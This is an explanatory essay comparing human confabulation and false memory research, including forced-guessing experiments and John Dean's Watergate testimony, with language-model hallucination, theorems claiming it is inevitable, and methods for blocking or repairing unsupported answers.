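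One student said at first that he had no memory of the balloon ride. By the third interview, he was fairly certain that it had taken place at his school, that it had cost about ten dollars, and that his mother had taken the picture from the ground. The price and the school weren't in the photograph. Across all the students, less than 30% of what they said about the ride could have come from the photograph. It seems to have served mainly as proof that the ride had happened, and the students' imaginations and other memories supplied the rest.

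The rates for the genuine photograph (65.2%) and the fake one (20%) are not directly comparable, because the events were different and the students in the Slime study also heard a story that seemed to come from a parent. Two of the researchers later found that a fake written description of the balloon ride produced more false memories than a fake photograph of it. A written story lets readers fill in their own details instead of showing them many that may look wrong.

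How common such memories are also depends on how researchers define them. Lindsay and colleagues combined eight earlier experiments that used only a false family story and found that 116 of 374 people (31%) had a partial or complete false memory. In the studies that separated partial from complete memories, only 20% of people had a complete one. In the Slime experiment, students who reported images but no memory gave ratings much closer to those of students who reported nothing than to those of students who reported memories. Wade et al. (2018) argue that researchers should report false beliefs and false memories separately, since a person can accept that an event happened without seeming to remember it.

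The type of event also affects how many people form a false memory. In one experiment covered by the systematic review *Creating Memories for False Autobiographical Events in Childhood*, 15% of participants developed a false memory of being lost in a shopping mall and none developed one of having an enema. In another, 12% falsely remembered spilling a punch bowl at a wedding after thinking about it, and 36% did after a guided exercise in imagining it. Repetition also has an effect, as in a study described in *Current state of ‘lost in the mall’*, where nobody recalled a false event at the first interview and 20% did at the second.

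Later work supports the finding that a photograph can make a false claim more believable without being evidence for it. *Nonprobative photos rapidly lead people to believe claims* extends it to claims about people's own pasts and those of others, and Strange, Garry and colleagues found that photographs led people to immediately and confidently remember news events that had never happened. But photographs sometimes reduce false memories instead, according to the review *When Photographs Create False Memories*. Lindsay and colleagues caution that their result may not hold for other harmless childhood events, and that one cannot use their 65.2% figure to estimate how often albums lead therapy clients to false memories of abuse.

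## People who are pressed to answer, and how far models resemble them

The students who tried to remember the Slime prank could say that they remembered nothing, and many did. A witness in a police interview or a patient in a memory clinic may be less free to say so, because someone keeps asking and seems to expect an answer. Healthy people also make things up under that kind of pressure. A language model told to return only a concise answer seems to be in the same position, but researchers disagree about how closely it resembles a person under pressure.

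### Provoked and spontaneous confabulation

Clinicians call a confabulation provoked if it answers a direct question, and spontaneous if nothing outside the patient prompted it (*Confabulations in Cases of Dementia*). Henry's confabulation was provoked, because he was answering a question when he told his doctor he had been married for four months. A patient who sets off for a job he left decades ago is confabulating spontaneously.

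The German psychiatrist Karl Bonhoeffer made a similar distinction in 1901, when he described a "confabulation of embarrassment" that covers a gap in memory. According to *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, the patient often fills the gap with real memories from the wrong time, and healthy people can do this too. Michael Kopelman, a British neuropsychiatrist, later named the two kinds "provoked" and "spontaneous" confabulation. *The Science-Based Pathways to Understanding False Confessions and Wrongful Convictions* summarises his view that provoked confabulation is a normal response to a weak memory. It is fairly common and usually temporary, while spontaneous confabulation is rare and may result from brain damage. In Kopelman's 1987 study, healthy people who tried to recall a story after a long delay made errors much like those of patients with amnesia or dementia.

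The two kinds probably have different causes. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* reports that a wish to fill gaps or avoid embarrassment seems to explain some of the false answers patients give in conversation, but researchers found no such link in patients who act on their false ideas. Their content also differs. *A Causal Theory of Mnemonic Confabulation* describes the false remarks patients make when invited to comment as plausible and often ordinary, whereas spontaneous confabulations can be bizarre and contradict one another.

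A chatbot writes only when it receives a prompt, and its false statements are usually plausible. If they resemble any human confabulation, they resemble the provoked kind, so healthy people questioned in experiments are a better comparison than patients who deny their blindness.

### Made-up answers that turn into memories

In 1998 the psychologists Jennifer Ackil and Maria Zaragoza tested what happens to answers people invent under pressure. *Factors affecting the forced confabulation effect* (Riesthuis, Otgaar and colleagues, 2023) describes the design, which many later studies have followed. Children aged six to ten and college students watched nine minutes of a film that included a birthday celebration, a boat trip and a quarrel. An interviewer then asked them about it, and some questions were about things that clearly weren't in the film. One group had to answer every question, guessing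 when in doubt, while the other answered only when certain. After a delay, the researchers asked whether participants remembered seeing each detail in the film or only discussing it in the interview.

Some of those who had been forced to guess now remembered their inventions as part of the film. They had known during the interview that they were guessing, so their first answers hardly count as confabulation. The answers become confabulation later, when people report them in good faith. The usual explanation is a source-monitoring error. As with the imagined classroom prank, people picture their answer and may later mistake what they pictured for part of the film.

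Approval from the interviewer makes people more likely to remember their invented answers as real. In a 2001 study by Zaragoza and colleagues, the interviewer met some invented answers with a neutral "OK" and told participants that others were correct. A week later, participants had more false memories after approval, were more confident in them, and were more likely to repeat the same invented detail at a later test. Rich and colleagues found a similar effect when people described the events in their own words, which is a harder test than agreeing to someone else's detail. Approval increased false recall even among participants who had received a specific warning that the interview was misleading.

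People can come to remember whole events in this way, though it seems to take longer. In an experiment by Chrobak and Zaragoza, participants watched a film in which a camp counsellor stood up to make an announcement, lost her balance and knocked food off a table. The interviewer told them that a prank had caused the fall, and made them say what the prank was and who had played it. After one week there was no robust sign of false memories, but after eight weeks participants remembered their invented pranks as real. Chrobak and Zaragoza think people are more likely to remember an invention as real if it explains something they actually saw.

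Riesthuis and colleagues combined 25 results from 12 studies with 1,387 participants. They measured the effect as Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores divided by the spread of the scores. At a g of 0.87, the average person in the higher-scoring group would score above about 81% of the other group, if scores follow a bell curve.

| Results included | Number | Average g | 95% confidence interval |
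|---|---|---|---|
| Forced answers against a control | 16 | 0.87 | 0.55 to 1.20 |
| Forced answers against voluntary ones | 9 | −0.36 | −0.60 to −0.12 |
| All results | 25 | 0.61 | 0.21 to 1.00 |
| Comparisons within the same people | 7 | 1.12 | 0.55 to 1.70 |
| Comparisons between different people | 18 | 0.32 | −0.06 to 0.70 |

The headline figure of 0.61 mixes two comparisons. Sixteen results compare forced answers with a control, and only these test whether forcing people to answer creates false memories. The other nine compare people who had to answer with people who could say "I don't know" but made something up anyway. Riesthuis and colleagues advise caution because the effect appeared mainly in studies that compared the same people's memories for different details, and the average for studies that compared different people could be zero. But the nine comparisons with voluntary answers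 make up half of the results in that second group and pull its average down, so the low average is a poor reason to doubt the effect.

Another caution, which is harder to answer, is that some of the false memories may come from misleading questions and not from the pressure to answer. For example, "What logo was on the suspect's shirt?" implies that the shirt had a logo. The studies' results also vary so much that a new study comparing forced answers with a control could plausibly find anything from a slight reverse effect to a very large effect in the expected direction.

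Studies by Kathy Pezdek and colleagues illustrate the negative figure for voluntary answers. People watched a video of a carjacking and answered questions about it, some of which were unanswerable. About a week later, those who had been free to say "I don't know" were more likely to repeat their invented answers than those who had been forced to guess. Riesthuis and colleagues suggest that freely chosen answers contain more of the detail that makes a memory feel real. Selection probably also plays a part, because people who can decline to answer drop the guesses they find silly and keep the ones they already half believe. Letting people decline therefore prevents many invented answers, but the ones they still give may last longer.

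### What the option to say nothing is worth

Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, measured how much people gain when they can choose which questions to answer. They used two scores. Quantity is the share of everything asked about that a person gets right, and accuracy is the share of the person's answers that are right. Suppose five people were present at a crime and a witness correctly names three. Her quantity is 60% and her accuracy is 100%. If she also names someone who was not there, her quantity stays at 60% but her accuracy falls to 75%. When someone has to answer every question, the two scores are equal.

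In Koriat and Goldsmith's account, a person deciding whether to answer finds the best answer available, estimates the chance that it is right, and compares that estimate with a threshold. The threshold depends on the reward for a right answer and the penalty for a wrong one. The person answers if the estimate reaches the threshold, and otherwise says "I don't know" or leaves a blank.

To test this, they gave 71 students at the University of Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions, such as the name of the first Roman emperor. In the first round, the students had to answer every question and rate their confidence in each answer. They then took the same test again for money, and could leave questions blank. Some students gained one shekel for each right answer and lost one for each wrong answer, while others lost ten for each wrong answer. About half the students chose from a list of answers, and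 the rest had to supply their own. The table converts that second group's average scores into numbers of questions.

| Condition | Right | Wrong | Blank | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Had to answer | 28 | 32 | 0 | 46.7% |
| Could leave blanks, wrong answer costs 1 | 23 | 7 | 30 | 76.4% |
| Could leave blanks, wrong answer costs 10 | 23 | 3 | 34 | 88.1% |

With the smaller penalty, students who were allowed to leave blanks withheld about 25 of the 32 wrong answers and about five of the 28 right ones. They had left out answers they doubted, not remembered anything new, as only 1.1% of answers differed between the two rounds. Their average confidence was 89% in the answers they gave and 29% in those they withheld.

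The larger penalty reduced the number of right answers, although the table shows 23 for both groups. The students who faced it happened to know more at the start. Once Koriat and Goldsmith adjusted for that, the share of questions answered correctly was 39.1% with the larger penalty and 44.6% with the smaller one, averaged over both kinds of test. The easiest wrong answers to remove are those in which a person has almost no confidence. After that, each further gain in accuracy means giving up more right answers.

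These payments work like the confidence targets that Kalai and colleagues proposed for testing models. The smaller penalty makes answering worthwhile above 50% confidence, and the larger one above 91%. The students who had to supply their own answers behaved as though their thresholds were about 50% and 80%. They were a little too willing to answer under the larger penalty, but they adjusted to the penalty without any training in the task. The small open models in Moon's tests hardly responded to the stated target.

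### When confidence is a poor guide

Leaving blanks helps only if people can tell their right answers from their wrong ones, and calibration alone does not guarantee that. Someone who is 50% confident in every answer, and right half the time, is perfectly calibrated. But she has no reason to withhold one answer rather than another, so being allowed to leave blanks does not help her.

Koriat and Goldsmith looked for questions that would cause this problem in practice. They gave 30 students a test that mixed ordinary questions with deceptive ones, such as the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, though many people confidently answer Sydney. On the deceptive questions, the students were right 12% of the time, but their confidence averaged 32%. They still relied on their confidence to decide what to answer, because they had no better guide.

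| Questions | Accuracy when forced | Accuracy with blanks allowed | Share of all questions answered correctly with blanks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 27.9% | 75.0% | 22.3% |
| Deceptive | 11.8% | 21.0% | 7.6% |
| Ordinary and very hard, mixed | 11.2% | 63.0% | 8.6% |

The last row shows that difficulty alone doesn't explain the results on the deceptive questions. Koriat and Goldsmith combined ordinary questions with some that hardly anyone could answer, so that the students knew about as little as they did on the deceptive set. Letting them leave blanks still raised accuracy from 11.2% to 63.0%, because people can easily tell when nothing comes to mind. On the deceptive questions, wrong answers came to mind, which made it harder for students to tell that they didn't know.

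Letting people say "I don't know" therefore works well when they can recognise that they don't know, but helps little when their errors feel like knowledge. Models seem to be similar, since being allowed to decline led them to express doubt about most, but not all, of the persistent errors that Kim and colleagues found.

### John Dean's testimony

Outside the laboratory, there is rarely a record that shows exactly where a witness went wrong. One exception is the testimony of John Dean, President Nixon's former counsel. In June 1973 he told a Senate committee how the White House had covered up its part in the 1972 Watergate break-in at the Democratic Party's offices. His 245-page opening statement described dozens of meetings in such detail that some writers called him "the human tape recorder". The committee then learned that Nixon had secretly recorded conversations in his office.

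*John Dean's Memory* (Neisser, 1981) compares Dean's account of two of these conversations with the published transcripts. Dean testified that when he came in on 15 September 1972, Nixon asked him to sit down, told him he had done a good job, and was pleased that the criminal charges had stopped with Gordon Liddy, a minor figure. Dean said he replied that he could not take the credit and that the cover-up might one day unravel. The transcript of the opening contains none of this. Later in the meeting, Dean assured Nixon that "nothing is going to come crashing down". Nixon did praise him at one point, for putting his fingers in the leaks, but Dean did not remember the phrase.

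Dean became more specific under questioning. Senator Howard Baker asked whether Nixon had actually said that no one in the White House had been charged. Dean first gave vague replies, then admitted, "I can't recall it." When Baker kept asking for Nixon's words, Dean conceded that he had inferred Nixon's pleasure at the outcome. But when Baker pressed him again, he said Nixon had expressed appreciation for how difficult the job had been. Baker asked if that was close to the exact language, and Dean said it was. Dean also insisted that he had told Nixon the matter had been "contained", a word that is not in the transcript. Neisser thinks the hard questioning may have increased Dean's credibility overall, because he seemed to have a good memory for the sense of a conversation and for an occasional exact phrase.

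Dean remembered the first hour of a meeting on 21 March 1973 much better. He had prepared a report for Nixon in advance, including the warning that there was a cancer close to the presidency, and probably went over it many times afterwards. But he forgot nearly everything after Nixon's chief of staff, Bob Haldeman, joined them. At the 21 March meeting, Nixon said repeatedly that he could get a million dollars to pay off the burglars. Dean remembered the remark but placed it in a meeting eight days earlier, and said he could "very vividly recall" Nixon rolling back his chair and leaning over to Haldeman as he made it. The remark isn't in the transcript of that earlier meeting.

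He had tried to ground his testimony by going through a file of newspaper clippings and using each article to work out what he had been doing at the time. The clippings could remind him of events and dates, but they didn't record what anyone had said in a private office, so he had to supply that himself. He still got the date of the million-dollar remark wrong.

Neisser doubts that Dean was lying. The real conversation of 15 September was as damaging to Nixon as the one Dean described, so Dean had little to gain by changing it. A liar could also have agreed with Baker at once instead of admitting that he couldn't recall. Neisser allows that some changes may have been deliberate, especially the warning Dean claimed to have given. Most of the errors make Dean seem wiser or more important than he was, which would be expected whether he was lying or was vain and had an ordinary memory.

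Neisser mainly concludes that Dean was right about the larger facts, which were that there was a cover-up and that Nixon knew about it and approved of it. Dean seems to have taken what was common to many meetings and turned it into scenes with particular words and gestures. Neisser calls such memories "repisodic", because what feels like one episode represents a repeated pattern. He analysed only two conversations and suspected that Dean reconstructed more than most people would, since the stakes were high and Dean was ambitious. The case doesn't show how often witnesses do this, but it does show that their sincere errors can be detailed and confidently held.

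### Hinton's comparison and its critics

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, thinks language models make things up in much the same way as people. In 2023 he told *MIT Technology Review* that "confabulation is a signature of human memory", and in lectures he has used Dean as his example. He argues that brains and neural networks both store what they have learned in the strengths of connections, not as files, and rebuild a memory when they need it. They rebuild whatever seems plausible given those connections, so the same process produces both true and false memories. He accepts that people usually get closer to the truth than models do.

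The research supports this argument's claims about people. Dean's accurate and inaccurate memories came with similar detail and confidence, as did the students' memories of real events and of the Slime. Hinton's description of models also fits the way they predict tokens. But "rebuilding from connections" would describe almost any system that learns without storing exact copies, and such systems could go wrong for different reasons.

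Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of large language models, objected in 2024 that two systems can make similar mistakes without sharing a mechanism. One of his regular examples of a hallucination is a chatbot's false claim that he has a pet chicken called Henrietta.

The chicken does seem different from Dean's mistakes. Dean moved a real remark to the wrong day and attributed to Nixon opinions that Nixon really held, whereas Henrietta isn't based on any event in Marcus's life. But the chicken differs less from forced confabulation, because the people who invented a prank on the camp counsellor also had nothing to go on except the interviewer's question. Unlike the chatbot, they knew at the time that they were inventing it, and came to believe it only later.

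The philosophers Markus Pantsar and Regina Fabry objected to the metaphor itself in 2024. They argue that describing a program's mistakes with a word for something that happens in human minds encourages people to think that chatbots have minds like ours. This is a fair warning about how readers may take the word, even when a writer defines it by what the program does. But neither the warning nor a better word would settle whether the program's errors and people's errors have similar causes.

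Sui and colleagues (2024) offered some evidence for the comparison. They analysed several benchmarks of hallucinated and accurate text, and found that the hallucinated text was more coherent and more like a story. They connect this to the way people use stories to make sense of things, and argue that the tendency may have some value. The chicken shed explanation and Dean's accounts of scenes in the Oval Office are also neater than the truth.

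However, models learn to write from human text, which contains many stories, so a model would probably produce story-like text when it lacked the facts even if nothing inside it resembled human memory. Invented text may also read more like a story because it can leave out awkward details that accurate text has to include. The finding is good evidence that models' confabulations resemble people's, but much weaker evidence that they are produced in the same way.

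### How far the likeness goes

Models and people behave similarly in several ways that experiments have tested. Both tend to answer when pressed, whether or not they have the facts. When allowed to decline, both give fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones. A question with a false assumption can lead either to invent details, and the invented answer may sound just like a true one.

An interviewer who wants fewer invented answers should ask open questions, accept "I don't know" and avoid approving of answers she can't check. The similarities between people and models make these methods worth trying with models too, and researchers can measure how well they work without settling whether models resemble people internally.

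There is much less evidence that the causes are similar. The most promising candidate for a shared cause is familiarity. Koriat and Goldsmith cite experiments in which seeing parts of a question beforehand made people feel more strongly that they knew the answer but did not help them remember it. In other experiments, seeing possible answers beforehand made people more confident, whether those answers were right or wrong. These findings closely resemble Anthropic's account of how a familiar name can stop its Claude model from declining to answer. Researchers in both fields changed the familiarity and observed the effect, which is stronger evidence than a resemblance between finished answers. But it shows at most that familiarity plays a similar role in people and models. Nobody has shown that brains and models compute familiarity in a similar way, and familiarity would explain only one kind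 of error.

A model also differs from Dean in having no experience of events to distort. Dean got the date wrong when he recalled the million dollars, but he was remembering something he had heard in the room with Nixon. When a model gives a false account of a meeting, it has only patterns learned from text and whatever is in its context. It can attach a real paper to the wrong researcher, which looks a little like Dean's mistake, but it never heard of the paper on one occasion and moved it to another.

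An invented answer also has different later effects in people and models. In the forced confabulation experiments, the invention changed the person's memory and came back a week or even two months later. Answering a question does not change a model's weights, so an invention can affect later answers only if the text stays in the context or the system saves it as a note. Deleting the text removes that influence completely. An interviewer cannot delete a witness's false memory, and some participants kept theirs despite a warning.

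Social pressure and training rewards are easy to confuse because both can encourage guessing. A person under questioning may want to help or to avoid looking foolish, and may be afraid of the person asking. She usually knows that she is guessing, and she can refuse to answer. Training rewards change the model's weights before the user asks anything, so they can explain its guessing without supposing that it feels anything when a user insists on an answer.

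People and models respond differently to feedback. *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* reports a 20-patient trial of a treatment given in nine sessions over three weeks. Patients learned short passages, tried to recall them, and then heard which of their answers were right and which were wrong. The treated patients improved, but the sessions combined memory practice with feedback, so the trial can't show how much of the improvement came from hearing about mistakes. Still, the result suggests that correction may help, in contrast to interviewers' approval of invented answers. A model in ordinary use can correct itself when a user points out an error, but its weights stay the same, so it has the same tendency to guess with the next user. Developers have to train it again to change that tendency.

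## Whether a different architecture could end confabulation

Retraining can make a model guess less, but researchers disagree about whether it could ever stop a model from making things up. Their answers depend on what they think causes it.

### Four views of the fault

Some theorists think hallucination is inevitable in any language model. Xu, Jain and Kankanhalli (2024) offer a mathematical proof in *Hallucination is Inevitable*. If they are right, no change of architecture, training data or prompt will eliminate hallucinations. Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) add further proofs in *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, and argue that a finite model cannot store an unlimited number of facts without distorting some of them.

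Gary Marcus and Yann LeCun blame the present architecture. Marcus argued in his 2001 book *The Algebraic Mind* that ordinary neural networks lack separate records for individual people and things, and he has long called for hybrid systems that add explicit facts and rules. A system with an accurate record of Marcus's pets could have checked it before mentioning a chicken called Henrietta. LeCun objects to writing one token at a time. In talks in 2023, he argued that if each token has a probability e of leading away from the correct answers, an answer of n tokens is correct with probability

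P(correct) = (1 − e)ⁿ

If each token independently had a 0.1% chance of making the answer wrong, an answer of 1,000 tokens would be correct only 37% of the time. LeCun wants systems that use a model of the world to plan an answer before writing it. Both men predict that larger versions of today's models will keep making things up, and that systems with the missing part will do much better.

Kalai and colleagues attribute confabulation to the way developers train and grade models. They think current kinds of models would confabulate much less if developers rewarded them for admitting uncertainty.

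Others propose checking what a model writes before anyone sees it. Hintsanen (2026), in *Hallucination as Output-Boundary Misclassification*, points out that people and models both come up with ideas before they have evidence for them. In this account, the fault is presenting an unsupported idea as an answer, so a good enough check could stop confabulation even if the model never improved. Xu and colleagues reach a similar practical conclusion because they think hallucination is inevitable. They want outside knowledge, programmed safeguards and human control wherever safety is at stake.

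### What the inevitability theorems prove

Xu and colleagues define a language model as any computer program that takes in text and always returns text. They assume that every question has exactly one correct answer. A model hallucinates if, at every stage of its training, it answers at least one question incorrectly.

The proof uses diagonalisation, a method the mathematician Georg Cantor devised to show that some infinite sets are larger than others. It lists all the models along one side of a grid and all the questions along the other, then defines the correct answers so that each model gets at least one wrong. With three models and three yes-or-no questions, the grid could look like this.

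| | Question 1 | Question 2 | Question 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | **Yes** | Yes | No |
| Model 2 | No | **Yes** | Yes |
| Model 3 | Yes | No | **No** |
| Answer defined as correct | No | No | Yes |

The correct answer to each question is the opposite of the answer in bold, so every model is wrong at least once. The same method works for an infinite list of models, including every model at every stage of training.

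A stronger version of the proof shows that every model makes infinitely many errors. If answers can be any text, the proof can choose a correct answer to question 100 that differs from the answers of the first 100 models, and do the same for every other question. Model 3 is then wrong about question 3 and every question after it. Mohsin and colleagues' own proof of this result contains a slip. They assign question k to the model numbered k mod (k + 1), the remainder after dividing k by k + 1, which is always k. Their construction therefore guarantees only one error per model, though the result is correct.

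These theorems are weak as predictions because they define the truth so that it contradicts the models' answers. Real facts do not depend on what a model answers; the chemical symbol for gold is Au regardless. Xu and colleagues prove that for every model there is some possible set of correct answers that it gets wrong. They argue that this result carries over to the real world because their formal world is part of it, but the proof does not establish how well any model matches the actual facts.

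The theorems also apply to any program, including a database or one of Marcus's hybrids, so they give no reason to prefer one architecture to another. They count "I don't know" as an error too, unless it is the correct answer. Xu and colleagues accept in their discussion that a model that never answers never hallucinates. *Hallucination as a Computational Boundary* (2025), which presents a later version of the theorem, is stricter. In one of its examples, a model must produce a grammatical sentence that it is incapable of generating, and a refusal counts as failing the task. That may well be right, but a model that refuses hasn't made anything up.

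Mohsin and colleagues also use a theorem that Alan Turing proved in 1936, which does not depend on an artificial truth. It shows that no program can correctly decide, for every program and input, whether that program will stop or run forever. Any model that always answers "stops" or "runs forever" must therefore be wrong in infinitely many cases. If it made only finitely many errors, adding a list of corrections would produce a program that Turing proved impossible.

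This limits what models can compute, but it does not have to cause confabulation. A system could run the program in question for a minute, answer "stops" if it stops, and otherwise say "I don't know". It would leave many questions unanswered but never give a false answer. Mohsin and colleagues describe a choice between incompleteness and hallucination, which means a system can avoid hallucination by leaving some questions unanswered.

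### Infinitely many errors can still be rare

Even a proof that a model makes infinitely many errors does not show how often users will meet one. Suppose that half of all questions are one word long, a quarter are two words long, an eighth are three words long, and so on. A model that wrongly answers every question longer than 20 words would make infinitely many errors, but only about one question in a million (1/2²⁰) is that long.

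Suzuki, He and colleagues (2025) prove this in *Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible*. With enough correct training examples, drawn from the same mix of questions that users ask, the probability of an error can be arbitrarily low. This holds even when the set of correct answers guarantees that every model will get infinitely many questions wrong.

Suzuki and colleagues' proof uses a simple program, Rote Memorizer, which stores each training question with its answer and returns a blank for any other question. Once it has stored nearly every question that people ask, it rarely returns a blank. But the amount of data needed is impractical: for questions of up to 20 characters, written with 26 letters and a space, their formula requires more than 10³⁰ examples. They do not propose building the program. They also prove that no method could do much better if answers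 followed no pattern, so practical systems have to exploit the patterns in language and in the world.

They conclude that if hallucinations are a problem in practice, the cause is the data or the algorithm, not the limits of computation. That seems right, but it doesn't settle the dispute about architecture, because "algorithm" covers both a model's design and its training.

Suzuki and colleagues count a blank from Rote Memorizer as an error unless it happens to be an acceptable answer. If we instead count a blank as declining to answer, Rote Memorizer never confabulates, even after a single training example. More data only increases the number of questions it can answer.

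### A program that never makes things up

Kalai and colleagues use a similar program, made of a question-and-answer database and a calculator, to argue that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. The program can give the chemical symbol for gold or the sum of 3 and 8, and it outputs "I don't know" for any question the database and calculator can't answer. If the stored answers are right, it never makes an error.

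This refutes the claim that every possible system must confabulate, but the program isn't very useful. It answers a fixed set of questions, so a user who asks about gold in unexpected words may not get an answer. It can't summarise a medical consultation or explain a court's decision. Because nearly all its answers are "I don't know", the statistical lower limit on base models' errors does not apply to it.

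Some of this loss may be unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues cite theoretical work by Kalavasis and colleagues and by Kleinberg and Mullainathan showing that, for broad classes of languages, a model that produces text beyond its training examples must either produce some invalid text or fail to produce the full range of valid text. This work doesn't establish how much range a medical scribe or a legal research tool would have to give up, and a tool for a narrow task may not need much.

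### What a new architecture would have to change

The database and calculator are a different architecture, so the example gives Marcus some support. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* also gives him some support, because it accepts that a neural network is less reliable for publication titles than a database compiled from the same training data.

A poor architecture can also make errors unavoidable. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a trigram model, an old design that predicts each word from only the two before it. "She lost it and was completely out of" should end with "her mind", and the same sentence about a man should end with "his mind". Both openings end in "out of", so a trigram model makes the same prediction for both and gets at least half of them wrong. Models that take in the whole sentence don't have this problem, so in this case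 a better architecture did remove a whole class of errors.

Missing facts are harder to fix by redesign. The statistical argument about rare facts depends on a system learning to match its training text, but not on its writing one token at a time or using a particular kind of network. A world model might predict that a falling glass will break, but it could not predict a stranger's birthday. Like any other system, it would have to look up the birthday, decline to answer or guess.

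LeCun's formula correctly implies that a longer answer has more chances to go wrong, but it assumes that every token carries the same independent risk and that no later token can repair an error. In the audit of Google's AI Overviews, unsupported claims clustered in certain answers, which we wouldn't expect if errors were independent. Models that reason before answering can also correct early errors. The formula would also apply to people, who produce one word at a time too, as Kalai and colleagues remark.

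The best evidence so far for large improvements without a new kind of system comes from training. Google's two Gemini 4 models, which rarely give a wrong answer when they lack the right one, are still language models. This doesn't show that training could eliminate wrong answers, or that a hybrid could not do better. A fair test of Marcus's and LeCun's proposals would require a general assistant built their way and a count of the questions it declined as well as those it got wrong.

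### Blocking doubtful answers

Hintsanen tested a system that combines an instruction with a gate. The instruction tells the model to abstain if the evidence is insufficient. The gate is a separate program that blocks doubtful answers, using three scores between 0 and 1. A is the agreement among three answers to the same question. P is the overlap between the model's answers to the question and to a rephrased version of it. C is the share of the answer's main words that appear in the supplied text. The gate calculates

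S = 1 − (A + P + C)/3

and blocks the answer if S is above 0.55.

The test used 50 questions and three older OpenAI models. Ten questions came with enough information to answer them. The models should have abstained on the other 40, for example because the text lacked the answer or two sources contradicted each other. The table gives the share of all 50 questions on which the models hallucinated.

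| Model | No safeguard | Instruction only | Gate only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 38% | 0% | 20% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | 30% | 0% | 18% | 0% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 50% | 6% | 24% | 4% |

Hintsanen concludes that the two safeguards work best together, but for the two GPT-4o models the instruction alone did just as well on these questions, and adding the gate helped GPT-3.5-turbo on only one more question. With both safeguards, the GPT-4o models wrongly declined one of the ten answerable questions, so the true rate could be below 1% or above 40%. The zero error rates are also uncertain, because a model that makes no errors on 40 unanswerable questions could still have a true error rate of about 7%.

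On its own, the gate let the GPT-4o models answer seven of the ten questions whose sources contradicted each other. The models chose one source and kept to it, so their answers agreed with one another and used words from the text. Even with the lowest scores that Hintsanen reports for these cases (0.67, 0.46 and 0.26), S comes to only 0.54, just below the cut-off. The gate can detect unstable answers, but it can miss a model that answers consistently because it has ignored half of the evidence.

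A larger test gives stronger evidence for the gate. Hintsanen gave the models 100 questions with no supporting text and told them to abstain. GPT-3.5-turbo abstained on 62 without the gate and on all 100 with it. A gate can therefore compensate for a model that follows instructions poorly. But the test counted every answer as a hallucination, including true ones from memory, so a program that blocked every answer would have scored perfectly.

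*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* reports a similar check with much stronger models on 4,326 questions from SimpleQA. Each model answered each question twice, then judged whether its two answers were consistent. If they were, the system gave the first answer; otherwise, it abstained. The shares of wrong answers in the table can be calculated from the published scores.

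| Model | Correct | Wrong | Correct with check | Wrong with check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 71% | 28% | 61% | 9% |
| GPT-5 | 49% | 44% | 42% | 14% |
| Grok 4 | 49% | 47% | 36% | 15% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 37% | 30% | 34% | 20% |

The check removed about two-thirds of the wrong answers for three of the models and a third for Claude. It also removed 3 to 13 percentage points of correct answers, which would lower a model's rank on an ordinary leaderboard. Of the answers Claude still gave, about 37% were wrong, since a consistency check can't catch an error that a model makes both times.

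Some methods offer a statistical guarantee. Terven and colleagues describe one, conformal abstention, which uses questions with known answers to set a cut-off for showing an answer. It can keep the chance of showing a wrong answer below, say, 5%, provided that new questions come from the same mix as the old ones. But the 5% is a share of all questions, including those the system declines, so a system that answers only one question in ten could get half of its answers wrong and still meet the guarantee.

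### Repairing an answer after the model has written it

Blocking a whole answer discards the parts that are right. In *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) tried to repair only the unsupported claims. They used RAGTruth, a collection of answers in which people have marked the passages that the source doesn't support. A detector flagged 916 answers, a program split them into 7,926 claims, and a language model compared each claim with the source and judged 3,014 to be unsupported.

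The researchers compared three repairs: deleting the claim, replacing it with a passage from the source, and having a model rewrite it. If the second or third method found no acceptable replacement, it deleted the claim. One answer included the claim that a woman "was arrested on March 26 and could face 15 years in prison". The source gave the possible sentence but not the date. Deletion removed both details, while rewriting produced "She could face 15 years in prison."

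Three language models then judged whether the answers still contained unsupported content. One of them, Qwen-2.5-32B, had also checked the claims. The table shows the share of answers in which the models found unsupported content.

| Judge | Before repair | Deleted | Replaced | Rewritten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-32B | 93.6% | 54.4% | 61.9% | 65.2% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 91.4% | 65.3% | 69.1% | 70.5% |
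| Gemma-2-27B | 99.2% | 95.0% | 96.4% | 97.7% |

All three judges scored the same rewritten answers, but the measured improvement was 28 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 21 with Llama and 1.5 with Gemma. Gemma rejected nearly every answer, including 98% of those that people had marked as clean, so its scores could show little improvement from any repair. The other two judges also rejected about three-quarters of the clean answers. All three ranked the repairs in the same order, which makes the order more believable than any of the percentages.

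Deletion did best by this measure, but it kept only 62% of the claims, compared with 79% for rewriting. The measure doesn't penalize lost content, so deleting the whole answer would score even better. Mulakkayala and colleagues did not measure whether the repaired answers were useful, and they say their results can't show which method readers would prefer.

The repairs also damaged or shortened answers that may have been fine. The pipeline edited 83.5% of the answers that people had marked as clean. Where the researchers could match claims to the human markings, only 40% of the claims the model flagged were really unsupported. The model also missed 14% of the unsupported claims, and the initial detector had already overlooked 203 faulty answers, which therefore went unrepaired. A better checker would reduce both kinds of mistake, but a checker that is itself a language model also makes errors.

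### Databases, proof checkers and quotations

Simpler programs can give firmer guarantees because they follow fixed rules instead of estimating what is plausible, but those guarantees cover only part of what a user wants to know.

| Method | What it guarantees | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up a database | The value shown is the value stored | Whether the entry is correct, and whether the query matches the question |
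| Checking a formal proof | The conclusion follows from the stated assumptions | Whether the formal statement says what the user meant |
| Copying a quotation | The words appear in the source | Whether they support the claim, and whether the source is right |

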